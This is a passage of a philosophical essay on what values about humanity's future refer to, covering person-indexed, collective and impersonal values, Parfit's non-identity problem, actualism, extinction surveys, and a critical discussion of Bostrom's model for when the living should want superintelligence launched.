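# What a Value About Humanity's Future Must Refer To

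## What it means for a value to refer to something

A person who cares about humanity's future may care about the people alive today, about whoever comes to live later, about humanity as one thing that continues through time, or about welfare and achievement no matter who has them. In ordinary speech, people express any of these concerns by saying, "I want humanity to have a good future." Philosophers who work on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, treat them as separate concerns. They can lead to different judgments when a choice affects who will live, how many will live, or whether they will be human.

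Human extinction is the most discussed case. Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be terrible for some reason beyond the deaths of billions, since billions will die even if humanity survives. Some say the further reason is that extinction would prevent a vast number of flourishing lives. Others say that humanity is itself valuable and that we ought to conserve it, as we do other valuable things that already exist. Both groups want humanity to survive, but they differ on whether the value lies in future good lives or in humanity itself.

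### Terminal values and utility functions

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, while something she values only as a means to something else has instrumental value for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes one way to tell the two apart, which is to keep asking what is good about a thing. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something is good in itself. Questions about humanity's future can stop in different places. One person may value humanity's survival for its own sake, while another wants humanity to survive because survival will bring a great deal of happiness. The second person's terminal value is happiness, so she would not object if some other population brought as much.

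A utility function states terminal values exactly. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes and choose under uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) works through a small example. Your sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives gets 1 and the outcome in which she dies gets 0. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

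EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So you give your sister the penicillin, even though penicillin isn't in the utility function. Its value comes entirely from the probabilities. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, you would no longer value it, but you would value your sister's life as much as before. In this scheme, an outcome is a whole course of events. If saving your sister led to a black hole swallowing the Earth, you would score her recovery and the black hole together as one outcome.

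The essay then uses this framework to answer an old argument for universal selfishness, which says that a mother who helps her son really wants to believe he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. If that were so, she would be indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind was the same, even if in one of them her son had died and someone had deceived her about it. Mothers are not indifferent between such futures, and some die pushing a child out of the path of a truck. The mother does have to imagine her son alive in order to choose, but her utility function assigns high utility to his being alive, not to her imagining it.

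The object of a value is what a full statement of the value has to mention. The object of the mother's value is her son. If the value were selfish, its object would be her own state of mind. We can tell which it is by asking which differences between futures she would mind.

For a human being, a utility function is a tool for stating precisely what she values, not something written in her head. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a reference entry for AI researchers, similarly cautions that the concept of a terminal value does not usefully apply to every AI, and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things. For an artificial agent that does have a utility function, the entry equates the terminal value with maximising that function. This is a little loose, because maximising is what the agent does with the function, while what it values is whatever the function scores.

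Many philosophers say "intrinsic value" where others say "terminal value", which can mislead. G. E. Moore, who gave the term "intrinsic value" its modern prominence, proposed to test for it by imagining a thing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. This test can detect only value that depends on a thing's internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) therefore separates intrinsic value, which depends on those properties, from final value, which is value for its own sake. It argues that things and persons can have final value because of how they relate to something else. For example, you may treasure a ring for its own sake because it belonged to your grandmother, and an identical ring from a shop would not do. Moore's test misses this value because imagining the ring in isolation removes its connection to her.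 The test would also miss a concern for humanity that rests on its being the group we come from. Some philosophers would rather locate the value in a state of affairs, such as the survival of your grandmother's ring, than in the ring. The choice makes no difference to finding the object of the value, because either way the statement has to mention your grandmother.

### Particular individuals, and whoever fits the description

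Suppose Ana wants the captain of her local football club to have a good season. She may have a particular player in mind, Petra, whom she has followed for years; if Petra moves to another club in January, Ana's hopes go with her. Or she may want the captain to do well whoever the captain is, in which case her hopes pass to Petra's replacement. The first is de re concern, concern for a particular individual. The second is de dicto concern, concern that whoever fits a description should fare well. (The Latin phrases mean roughly "about the thing" and "about what is said".)

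The standard example in philosophy is about belief. W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956 that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean two things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains. Ralph may believe that there are spies, as nearly everybody does, or there may be a particular person whom he suspects, which would interest the FBI. In logical notation the difference lies in where the phrase "there is an x", written ∃x, stands:

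De dicto: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

De re: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

A de re report also stays true when we replace its term for a person or thing with another term for the same person or thing. If Ana wishes Petra well and Petra is the tallest player in the league, then the tallest player in the league is someone Ana wishes well, even if Ana has no idea how tall anyone is.

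Most concern for distant generations has to be de dicto. The encyclopedia entry imagines Sally, who has purely general grounds for thinking that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill, whom Brenda has been watching from her hotel window. Both women believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, but only Brenda seems to believe something about Bill himself. Some philosophers reject this contrast and hold that any description that picks out one individual is enough for a de re attitude. If they are wrong, someone thinking today about the people of the twenty-third century is in Sally's position, because she can describe them but isn't acquainted with any of them.

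De dicto concern can still involve particulars, though. Even if Ana's hopes pass from Petra to the next captain, they do not pass to the captain of a rival club, because they are tied to her club rather than to any particular player.

Values are also harder to interpret when people state them using indexicals, which are expressions whose reference can shift from one context to another, such as "I", "here", "now" and "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* separates two layers of meaning in such words. When John and Mary each say "I am hungry", the word "I" has the same fixed linguistic meaning, which philosophers following David Kaplan call its character, but it refers to John in his statement and to Mary in hers. What the word contributes on each occasion is its content. Kaplan's list of indexicals also includes "present" and "actual". The boundaries of what an indexical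 refers to can be loose, as in "Today we ride in automobiles", where "today" covers an era. The reference of "we" can vary at least as much, and a speaker who says "our future" may mean the future of her family, everyone now alive, or every human being who will ever live.

A value that contains an indexical is therefore incompletely stated. Suppose a charter written in 2026 commits its signatories to "the welfare of the people alive now". This wording could express two different values. On one reading, "now" always means the moment of signing, so in 2126 the charter still concerns the people of 2026, nearly all of them dead. On the other, "now" means whenever the charter is applied, so in 2126 it concerns the people alive then, hardly any of whom existed when it was signed.

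### Person-indexed, collective and impersonal values

A person-indexed value refers to particular people, such as everyone alive today. A collective value refers to one particular group or lineage, such as humanity, without referring to particular members. An impersonal value uses only general terms, such as welfare or knowledge, and mentions no particular person or group.

The difference shows up in the reference set, the set of individuals whose welfare or values a utility function counts. Suppose a function adds up welfare, meaning how well life goes for the one who lives it. A person-indexed function adds the welfare of the same list of named individuals in every outcome. A collective function adds the welfare of every member of one named lineage, H, which stays the same across outcomes although its members vary. An impersonal function adds the welfare of everyone who exists. Adding is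 the simplest rule, but a collective value might instead give weight to H's survival as such, and an impersonal one might count knowledge or works of art.

A value can refer to a particular thing without referring to any particular people, as Ana's refers to her club. Writers often overlook this and present the choice as one between caring about actual people and caring about good things in the abstract. These can seem like the only options because every value either refers to particular people or does not. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns finds that people who write about extinction treat humanity almost as a corporate body, which would be the same body even if it had different members. She compares it to a forest. Someone who wants a forest to last has to see that new trees replace the old, but she need not want any particular tree, and a second forest elsewhere would not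 be what she was trying to keep.

The collective option cannot be absorbed into either side of the two-way choice. The value cannot refer to a list of humanity's members, because the list of future members depends on what people choose, and a person who cares about the lineage need not care which list comes true. Nor can it refer to a general description, such as "beings capable of language, science and art", because beings of an unconnected origin could fit it perfectly. A defender of the two-way choice can still reply that nobody, on reflection, ought to mind whether our lineage or an equally good one flourishes. That is a serious position, but it concerns which values are justified, and does not show that collective values are impossible or really impersonal. Finneron-Burns draws on Bernard Williams for the contrary thought that it can matter to us that humans do science and make music,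 even if it is all the same from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or machines do.

What someone values is also a wider topic than what is good. Mogensen assumes for his purposes that the good is agent-neutral, meaning it reflects no particular individual's perspective. A terminal value can reflect such a perspective, as the mother's concern for her son does.

Person-indexed values differ from the person-affecting view, despite the similar names. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone; in Derek Parfit's phrase, "what is bad must be bad for someone". This is a general principle that doesn't refer to any particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* contrasts it with impersonal theories, which compare outcomes "regardless of just who does or will exist". The main difficulty for the person-affecting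 view is the non-identity problem, which is that a choice that changes who is born may leave no one worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Four futures

A small numerical example lets us compare these values on equal terms. In it, only ten humans exist, and they must choose between four futures.

| Future | The ten existing people | Who comes after them | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
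| 1 | 100 further units each | Nobody | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40 further units each | 100 descendants, group D, with 50 each | 5,400 |
| 3 | 40 further units each | 100 different descendants, group E, with 60 each | 6,400 |
| 4 | 40 further units each | 200 artificial minds with 60 each, and no further humans | 12,400 |

The total for Future 2, for instance, is 10 × 40 + 100 × 50. Nobody belongs to both D and E. The example assumes that welfare can be measured on one scale for everyone, and that all these lives are well worth living. It also assumes that the artificial minds have welfare, though whether real ones would is a large question. The four outcomes are certain, so probabilities don't matter.

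In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit sorts comparisons between outcomes by whether exactly the same people exist in both and, if not, whether the same number do. No two of the four futures contain exactly the same people. Futures 2 and 3 each contain 110 people, including the original ten. Every other pair differs in number if the artificial minds count as people. Parfit thinks comparisons between outcomes with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions.

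The example also separates three classes of people that the phrase "actual people" tends to conflate. Existing people are those alive now, here the ten. Necessary people are those who will exist whatever anyone chooses. In the example these are also the ten, but in real life the two classes can differ. A child conceived tomorrow far away, before a choice made here could affect the parents, is necessary but does not yet exist. Actual people are those who ever exist in the world as it turns out. If the ten choose Future 2, the members of D are actual and those of E are not, and choosing Future 3 reverses this. Nobody can therefore list all the actual people before the choice is made.

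### Swapping one element at a time

Replacing one element of a future with a counterpart that matches it in every other respect tests whether a value refers to that element. If the person who holds the value minds the replacement, the element belongs in the statement of her value. The four futures are too coarse for this test. Between Futures 2 and 3, the people change, but their welfare also rises from 50 to 60, so a preference between the two futures doesn't show which change produced it. Testing each element requires a separate variant in which only that element changes.

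The first test replaces D in Future 2 with 100 other descendants of the ten, who also get 50 each and match the members of D one for one in their lives, talents and characters. Someone who minds this change has a value that refers to the members of D. Someone who doesn't mind may still have a person-indexed value about the original ten, so the test must also include whether she would accept the disappearance of one of the ten if a perfect match took his place.

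To test whether a value refers to the lineage, we can replace D with 100 human beings who get 50 each but whose ancestry, upbringing and traditions do not come from the ten. The case is far-fetched, since it requires humans to have arisen twice, but it isolates the point of the forest comparison. A person who did not mind the first swap but objects to this one has a collective value. If she objects to neither, her value may be impersonal, or it may refer to human beings as a kind.

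The last swap changes the species but keeps the connection to the ten. Finneron-Burns mentions the possibility that *Homo sapiens* will disappear by evolving into another species, and Mogensen imagines minds emulated on computers from scans of human beings, with a psychology much like ours. In this swap, 100 successors of either kind replace D, again with 50 units each. Anyone who objects cares about human biology as well as descent. An objection to Future 4 would not establish this, because Future 4 replaces humans with machines, doubles the number of successors and, depending on how one defines "humanity", may also end the lineage.

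The matching has to be strict. If D would have been musical and the replacements are not, an objection may come from an impersonal value for music. The consequences must also match, or an instrumental value will look like a terminal one. For example, a person may resist the artificial minds only because she expects them to treat the ten badly, in which case a convincing assurance that they won't would end her resistance. Yudkowsky recommends asking "Would you do X if Y" to trace where a value comes from, but warns that misleading dilemmas can spoil the exercise. People have little practice with second humanities, and their first answers may reflect habits from ordinary cases, where lineage, species and welfare nearly always go together.

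A person's objection to a swap shows that something matters to her but not how much, and most people have more than one terminal value. We can measure how much it matters by improving the replacements' lives until she is indifferent. If she would accept the substitutes for D only once they had 55 units each instead of 50, then having D rather than the substitutes is worth 500 units to her across the group. If no improvement would be enough, she gives the identity of the people in D absolute priority over the welfare of their replacements.

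## Values that refer to people who already exist

The narrowest value of this kind refers only to the people alive now. A person who holds it wants their lives to go well and cares about later people only for their effects on those alive now. In the example of the four futures, she counts only the ten. They receive 10 × 100 = 1,000 units in Future 1 and 10 × 40 = 400 in each of the others, so she ranks Future 1 first and the other three equal. To her, the lives of D, however good, do not make up for the 60 units that each of the ten gives up in Future 2.

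She is just as indifferent to bad lives. If each member of D had −50 units, a life of misery, Future 2 would still score 400. Philosophers call a view like hers symmetric because it disregards both the happiness and the suffering of people whose existence depends on the choice. Many who accept disregarding the happiness are reluctant to disregard the suffering.

### Why necessary people add so few

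It may seem arbitrary to ignore a child who is certain to be born next year. Counting all necessary people, meaning those who will exist whatever we choose, would include that child, but very few such children are necessary. Which child a couple has depends on which of many millions of sperm reaches the egg, and a delay of seconds can change that. A choice that alters a few car journeys changes when the drivers get home and whom they hold up on the way, and the effects spread from there. Even a small disturbance of the air eventually changes the weather, which changes people's plans. Within months, a choice made in one town has probably changed which children people conceive on the other side of the world.

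About 130 million children are born each year. If a disturbance took three months to reach everyone, the necessary people still to be conceived would number about 30 million, compared with more than eight billion people already alive. So for nearly any choice with public consequences, it makes little difference whether we count only people already alive or all necessary people.

Carl Shulman has argued that the case for ignoring the distant future and attending to those alive today, on either view, rests on a doubtful empirical assumption that few necessary people will be around to benefit from what happens later. In an expected-utility sum, an unlikely possibility can outweigh all the others if it contains enough welfare. Suppose there is a 1% chance that medicine will let people alive today live for a million years. That chance alone gives each of them 10,000 expected years of life, compared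 with the 40 or so that an average person can otherwise expect.

The first of Shulman's three possibilities is life extension, and the second is distant aliens. Our influence can't travel faster than light, so until it reaches another part of the universe, the inhabitants there come into existence regardless of our choices and count as necessary. If they live for centuries or longer, a civilisation descended from ours might reach them in time to help or harm them. The third possibility is fission, in which one mind becomes two, for instance when someone copies a scanned brain. On one theory of personal identity, both resulting people existed all along and shared a body, so both are necessary, and copying could multiply the necessary population without limit. On a rival theory, fission is death and both successors are new people, so the argument fails.

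Shulman's argument makes the far future important to a person who counts only necessary people, but it gives her no reason to care about her descendants except as people who will develop medicine or build starships. The argument assumes that extra years keep adding value at the same rate and that we should take small probabilities at face value, so someone who rejects either assumption can resist it.

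### Bostrom's calculation for the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed application of a value about existing people. He asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives, although his earlier work in philosophy stressed the enormous number of future lives that extinction would prevent.

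His simplest model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

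(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

So a launch that would probably exterminate humanity still passes the test as long as the risk is below 97%. For the general formula, let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. A person who faces a constant yearly risk m can expect 1/m more years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀, which rearranges to

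x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The threshold depends heavily on how much a successful launch would lengthen and improve life. If it extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no gain in quality, the formula would put the threshold at 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

In practice people can also wait, and waiting may make the launch safer. Bostrom therefore supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, are

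E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the life she can expect before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years she then gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, she does best to launch at once. Otherwise, she should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever it was at the start. The table applies this to a starting risk of 50%.

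| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, more people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

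Discounting gives less weight to a year of life the later it comes. It makes living people more cautious about launching, because most of what they stand to gain lies centuries away. In Bostrom's discounted version, a life with a constant yearly risk of death m is worth 1/(m + ρ), where ρ is the yearly discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. Diminishing returns also make people more cautious, since few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

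In another model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build the system from a pause before its general release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly, so people alive today often do best with a pause of a few months or years at that point. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The best date also varies from person to person, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

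### What the critics dispute

Bostrom does not present the calculation as his full view. In a note at the top of an online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside a planned analysis from the impersonal perspective, and that the best timeline all things considered depends on factors he does not cover. In replies to readers, he wrote that he would not argue that the stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of rival ethical theories.

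In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after publishing the calculation that supports it. He also thinks most people, if asked, would accept no risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk, and he finds nothing about consent in the paper. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from another reader that a patient may have the final say about surgery and still want an analysis of the tradeoffs. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Haggstrom's point that patients may care about things the calculation leaves out.

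Another objection is that this reasoning would have had bad results if earlier generations had followed it. Any generation with 40 years left to live would take a gamble that ends in extinction if it fails, as long as the chance of living 1,400 years was more than 1 in 35. If our ancestors had believed they had such a chance and acted on it, we would probably not exist. But someone who counts only the living can answer that our ancestors would have had no reason to care about that, since we were not yet alive. The objection persuades only those who already think that later people, or the survival of humanity, matter.

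A different objection starts from Bostrom's remark that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of the living and give the remaining 3% 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch is worthwhile under the simple model. Many people would find this monstrous. Part of the problem is that the model adds up years without regard to who gets them, and someone who cares only about the living could adopt a fairer rule. But no rule about the living alone can account for the fact that some people survive this launch to have descendants, while a 97% chance of killing everyone would probably end humanity.

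Bostrom defends discussing the stance on the grounds that governments already work on a narrower basis. They spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in later millennia, and they care little even about living foreigners. Critics reply that governments also plan the storage of nuclear waste over centuries, and that nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive lived happily. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a person or a government can give the future some weight but much less than the present.

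### Counting welfare and counting preferences

The infertility case also raises the question of whether to count living people's welfare or their preferences, meaning how they themselves rank whole outcomes. Bostrom counts welfare, measured in quality-adjusted life years. Both approaches refer to the same people, but a person's preferences may concern events long after her death. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about possible future generations. He thinks concerns for living relatives roughly cancel out, since worry about grandchildren favours delay and worry about grandparents favours speed. Haggstrom points out that this accounting leaves out his own concern for future generations.

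The four futures show how much the distinction can matter. In the first row of the table below, the ten people care only about their own welfare. In the next row, each also values the continuation of the human line as much as 80 units of their own welfare, and does not regard the artificial minds as continuing it. In the last row, each gives the welfare of all later beings, human or not, one fiftieth of the weight they give their own.

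| What each of the ten cares about | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare only | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Own welfare and the human line | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Own welfare and all later welfare | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 2,800 |

Every row counts the same ten people, yet Future 4 is among the worst in two rows and the best in the last. To find out which future a value of this kind favours, we have to ask what the ten people's own values refer to, and the answer may be particular people, the human line or welfare wherever it occurs. Counting preferences therefore only moves the question of reference one step back. Nor can everyone pass the question on. If each of the ten wanted only that the others should get what they want, nothing would settle the ranking. Somebody has to care about something other than preferences. (Whether to use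 the values people have now, or those they would reach after more reflection, is a further question.)

Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants, even after her death. On that theory, counting the welfare of living people already includes counting their hopes for the future, so the two are not fully distinct. They are also linked in practice if, as Samuel Scheffler argues, many of our present projects would be pointless if no one lived after us.

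### What people judge about extinction

If counting preferences means asking what living people care about, surveys can supply part of the answer. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. In the study's terms, those who chose the second gap found extinction "uniquely bad". Parfit thought the second gap was greater and expected most people to disagree.

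The researchers randomly assigned the main study's 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. One was the plain version. Another replaced human beings with zebras, and a third had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. The last two kept the human deaths, but one reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and the other described a very long, happy future in both outcomes where humanity survives. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the plain and happy-future versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who regarded reducing the risk of human extinction or similar disasters as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

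| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who answer the plain version focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder and the happy future both had effects in every sample of the public, which supports this conclusion. The sterilisation result is less secure because the difference from the plain version fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample. Besides correcting an oversight, a prompt may also suggest to participants which considerations the researchers think important.

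The low figures for the plain version are weak evidence that most of us care mainly about the living, though some people cited them as such in the debate over Bostrom's paper. If the death of each 1% of the population counts as one unit of badness, and F is whatever extinction adds beyond the deaths themselves, then the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead is 80 units, and the gap between 80% and 100% is 20 + F. A participant who reasons this way will find extinction uniquely bad only if F is more than 60, which is equivalent to the deaths of over four and a half billion people. Someone who thought the loss of humanity's future was as bad as four billion deaths would still have answered with the majority.

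The experiments also don't separate concern for humanity from concern for welfare or achievement in general. Participants in the happy-future version were told that the future would bring more happiness and an end to war, but also that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. A person might respond to any of these, or to the survival of the human lineage. Researchers would have to add the lineage swap to the questions to tell these responses apart.

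In the most relevant later survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said that it would, as did 70% of a Chinese sample. The 2019 researchers had found 78% in a sample of 183 Americans. On average, though, one of the 2026 American samples ranked reducing the risk of extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order, and below reducing poverty and homelessness. The 2026 survey did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%, for which the main support is still the original team's own replications.

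Coleman and colleagues also asked participants why extinction would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Only the last is plainly about people who would already be alive when the catastrophe came. Participants could have endorsed "human progress" because they value humanity itself or because they value knowledge and art regardless of who has them.

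## Values that refer to people who do not yet exist

Adding later people to the list of those who count does not easily turn a duty to protect future generations into a person-indexed value, because our choices help determine who will exist and so who belongs on the list. The non-identity problem is therefore as much a difficulty for the longer list as for the person-affecting view.

### Parfit's argument, premise by premise

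Parfit imagines a community that must choose between depleting its natural resources and conserving them. Depletion makes life slightly better for everyone who lives in the next two centuries. After that, the quality of life is much lower than it would have been under conservation, though lives are still worth living. An argument that the community does nothing wrong by choosing depletion goes like this:

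1. The policy affects when people have children and with whom, so the people who live after two centuries of depletion would never have existed under conservation.
2. Because their lives are worth living, depletion does not leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. A choice is bad for someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. A choice is wrong, or makes the future worse, only if it is bad for someone.
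5. Depletion is therefore not wrong, and it does not make the future worse.

Parfit thought that such a large fall in the quality of life must give the community some moral reason against depletion. If he is right, at least one premise is false, and each has critics.

Premise 1 is hard to deny outright. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. A believer in rebirth might still deny the premise, since the same beings could return under either policy. The main reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that at the moment of choice any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist whichever policy the community adopts. Suppose her chance is the same tiny number q either way, and her life would contain 50 units of welfare after depletion and 60 after conservation. Depletion then lowers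 her expected welfare by 10q, so it is bad for her after all. But q is so close to zero that the harm to any one person seems far too small to explain what is wrong with depletion. Adding up the harms to everyone who might have existed would make the total large again, but a value that counts every possible person in proportion to her chance of existing no longer depends on anyone's identity.

Critics of premise 2 ask whom "they" refers to. If "the people of the twenty-fourth century" means whoever lives then, they are worse off after depletion than after conservation. Caspar Hare (2007) takes this approach in *Voices from another world*. The resulting value refers to people by description instead of by name.

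Some philosophers reject premise 3, arguing that a choice can harm or wrong a person without making her worse off. If the community's waste gives a child a painful disease three centuries later, the community may harm her by causing the pain, even though she owes her existence to the same policy. This is plausible for severe harms. But every life contains some pain, so defenders of this reply must explain why ordinary parents don't wrong their children by having them.

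Most people who think depletion is wrong reject premise 4, the person-affecting view. They hold that a lower quality of life makes a future worse no matter who lives in it, though some think effects on particular people matter too. Others object to the community's motives, such as its carelessness about whoever comes later, rather than to the consequences.

A few accept the conclusion. Their case is strongest in private life. In the encyclopedia entry's example, one of your parents could have had a happier child with a genetically better-endowed partner, but few of us would say your parents acted wrongly by having you. The conclusion is harder to accept when a whole society worsens living conditions for its successors.

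Whatever we decide about wrongness, the argument shows that a list of names captures little of what someone who values the future cares about. A value that refers only to the ten people ranks Futures 2 and 3 equally. If Future 2 gave each of the ten one extra unit of welfare, that value would favour it, even though the welfare of later people would be 1,000 units lower. This is a small-scale version of Parfit's depletion case.

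### Counting everyone who ever exists

Actualism, as used here, counts everyone who ever actually exists, including all future people, but not people who are merely possible. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, traces it to the intuition that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for actual people.

We apply it to the four futures by supposing that one of them is actual and noting who exists in that future. Then we score all four futures by those people's welfare, counting a person's welfare as zero in any future where that person does not exist.

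| If this future is actual | Who counts | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | The ten | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Future 2 | The ten and D | 1,000 | 5,400 | 400 | 400 |
| Future 3 | The ten and E | 1,000 | 400 | 6,400 | 400 |
| Future 4 | The ten and the 200 minds | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 12,400 |

Each future scores higher than the others when judged from its own standpoint. Future 3 gives later people more than Future 2 does, but it scores only 400 from the standpoint of Future 2, because the members of E do not count from that standpoint and the members of D get nothing in Future 3.

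The zeros depend on the assumption that a happy life is better for a person than never existing. Many philosophers reject this because they think never existing would then have to be worse for someone, and there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Spencer answers that a comparison can hold in the world where the person exists without holding in the world where she doesn't. For example, someone may prefer never having been born, even though she would then have had no preferences.

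The self-endorsing pattern does not always hold. The ten have 600 fewer units in Future 2 than in Future 1, so Future 2 comes first by its own standard only if the 100 members of D have more than 6 each. With 5 each, Future 2 would score 900 from its own standpoint, and Future 1 would score 1,000. If the members of D were miserable, Future 2 would score even lower. An actualist can therefore condemn a future that is bad enough for its own inhabitants, but has no way to choose among several good ones.

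Someone who is still choosing cannot use the table, because she doesn't yet know which row applies. Krister Bykvist, whom Spencer quotes, points out that to apply such a theory you must already know what you are going to do, and by then deliberation has no point. The chooser might try taking an average of the rows, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to choose each future. Future 1 would still score 1,000, while Future 4 would score 400 + 12,000p, where p is her probability of choosing it. Future 4 would beat Future 1 only if p were above 5%. The ranking would depend on her prediction of the very choice she wanted it to help her make.

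The view described so far, which Hare calls strong actualism, evaluates every option using the row for the actual world. It fails when all the options are bad. Suppose the ten had to create one of two people, each of whom would have −50 units. Whichever one they created, only her misery would count, so they ought to have created the other. They could know in advance that whatever they did would be wrong and that the alternative would have been right.

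Weak actualism assesses each option by its own row and permits it if it ranks first there. The verdict on an option doesn't depend on what anyone chooses, so people can at least consult the theory before choosing. In our example, though, it permits all four futures. Melinda Roberts's *Modal Ethics* (2018) attacks both versions of actualism with a case she calls Addition Plus. In the version Spencer describes, A can live alone with 10 units, A can have 11 while a second person, B, has 1, or each can have 5. If A lives alone, B does not exist and so does not count, and actualism faults the choice because A could have had 11. But A gets 11 only if B gets 1 when B could have had 5, and it seems unfair to fault people for avoiding that outcome. Roberts concludes that merely possible people matter too. Spencer notes that the case depends partly on equality, which he sets aside.

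Spencer's own proposal, stable actualism, still makes permissibility depend on what we choose, but adds that an option is permissible only if it would remain permissible once chosen. This rules out options that are permissible only as long as we don't choose them. On this view, in cases like Futures 2 and 3, we are obligated to create whoever we create. Spencer argues that once Future 2 had come about, the ten would know the members of D and be glad to have them, and it would be odd to expect them to wish that E had existed instead. The verdict may therefore reflect a familiar kind of attachment. But the ten would have become just as attached to E, so the prospect of attachment gives them no reason to choose one group over the other.

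Spencer accepts that his theory limits what deliberation can do. It lets the ten discard every option that would be wrong if they chose it, but then they must just pick among the rest, like Buridan's ass, the donkey standing between two equally good bales of hay. He considers this enough because whatever they pick will have been permissible. This is a coherent account of permission but a thin account of what someone values about the future, because the remaining options differ by as much as 11,400 units of welfare and she has no basis for preferring any of them.

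### Caring about whoever they turn out to be

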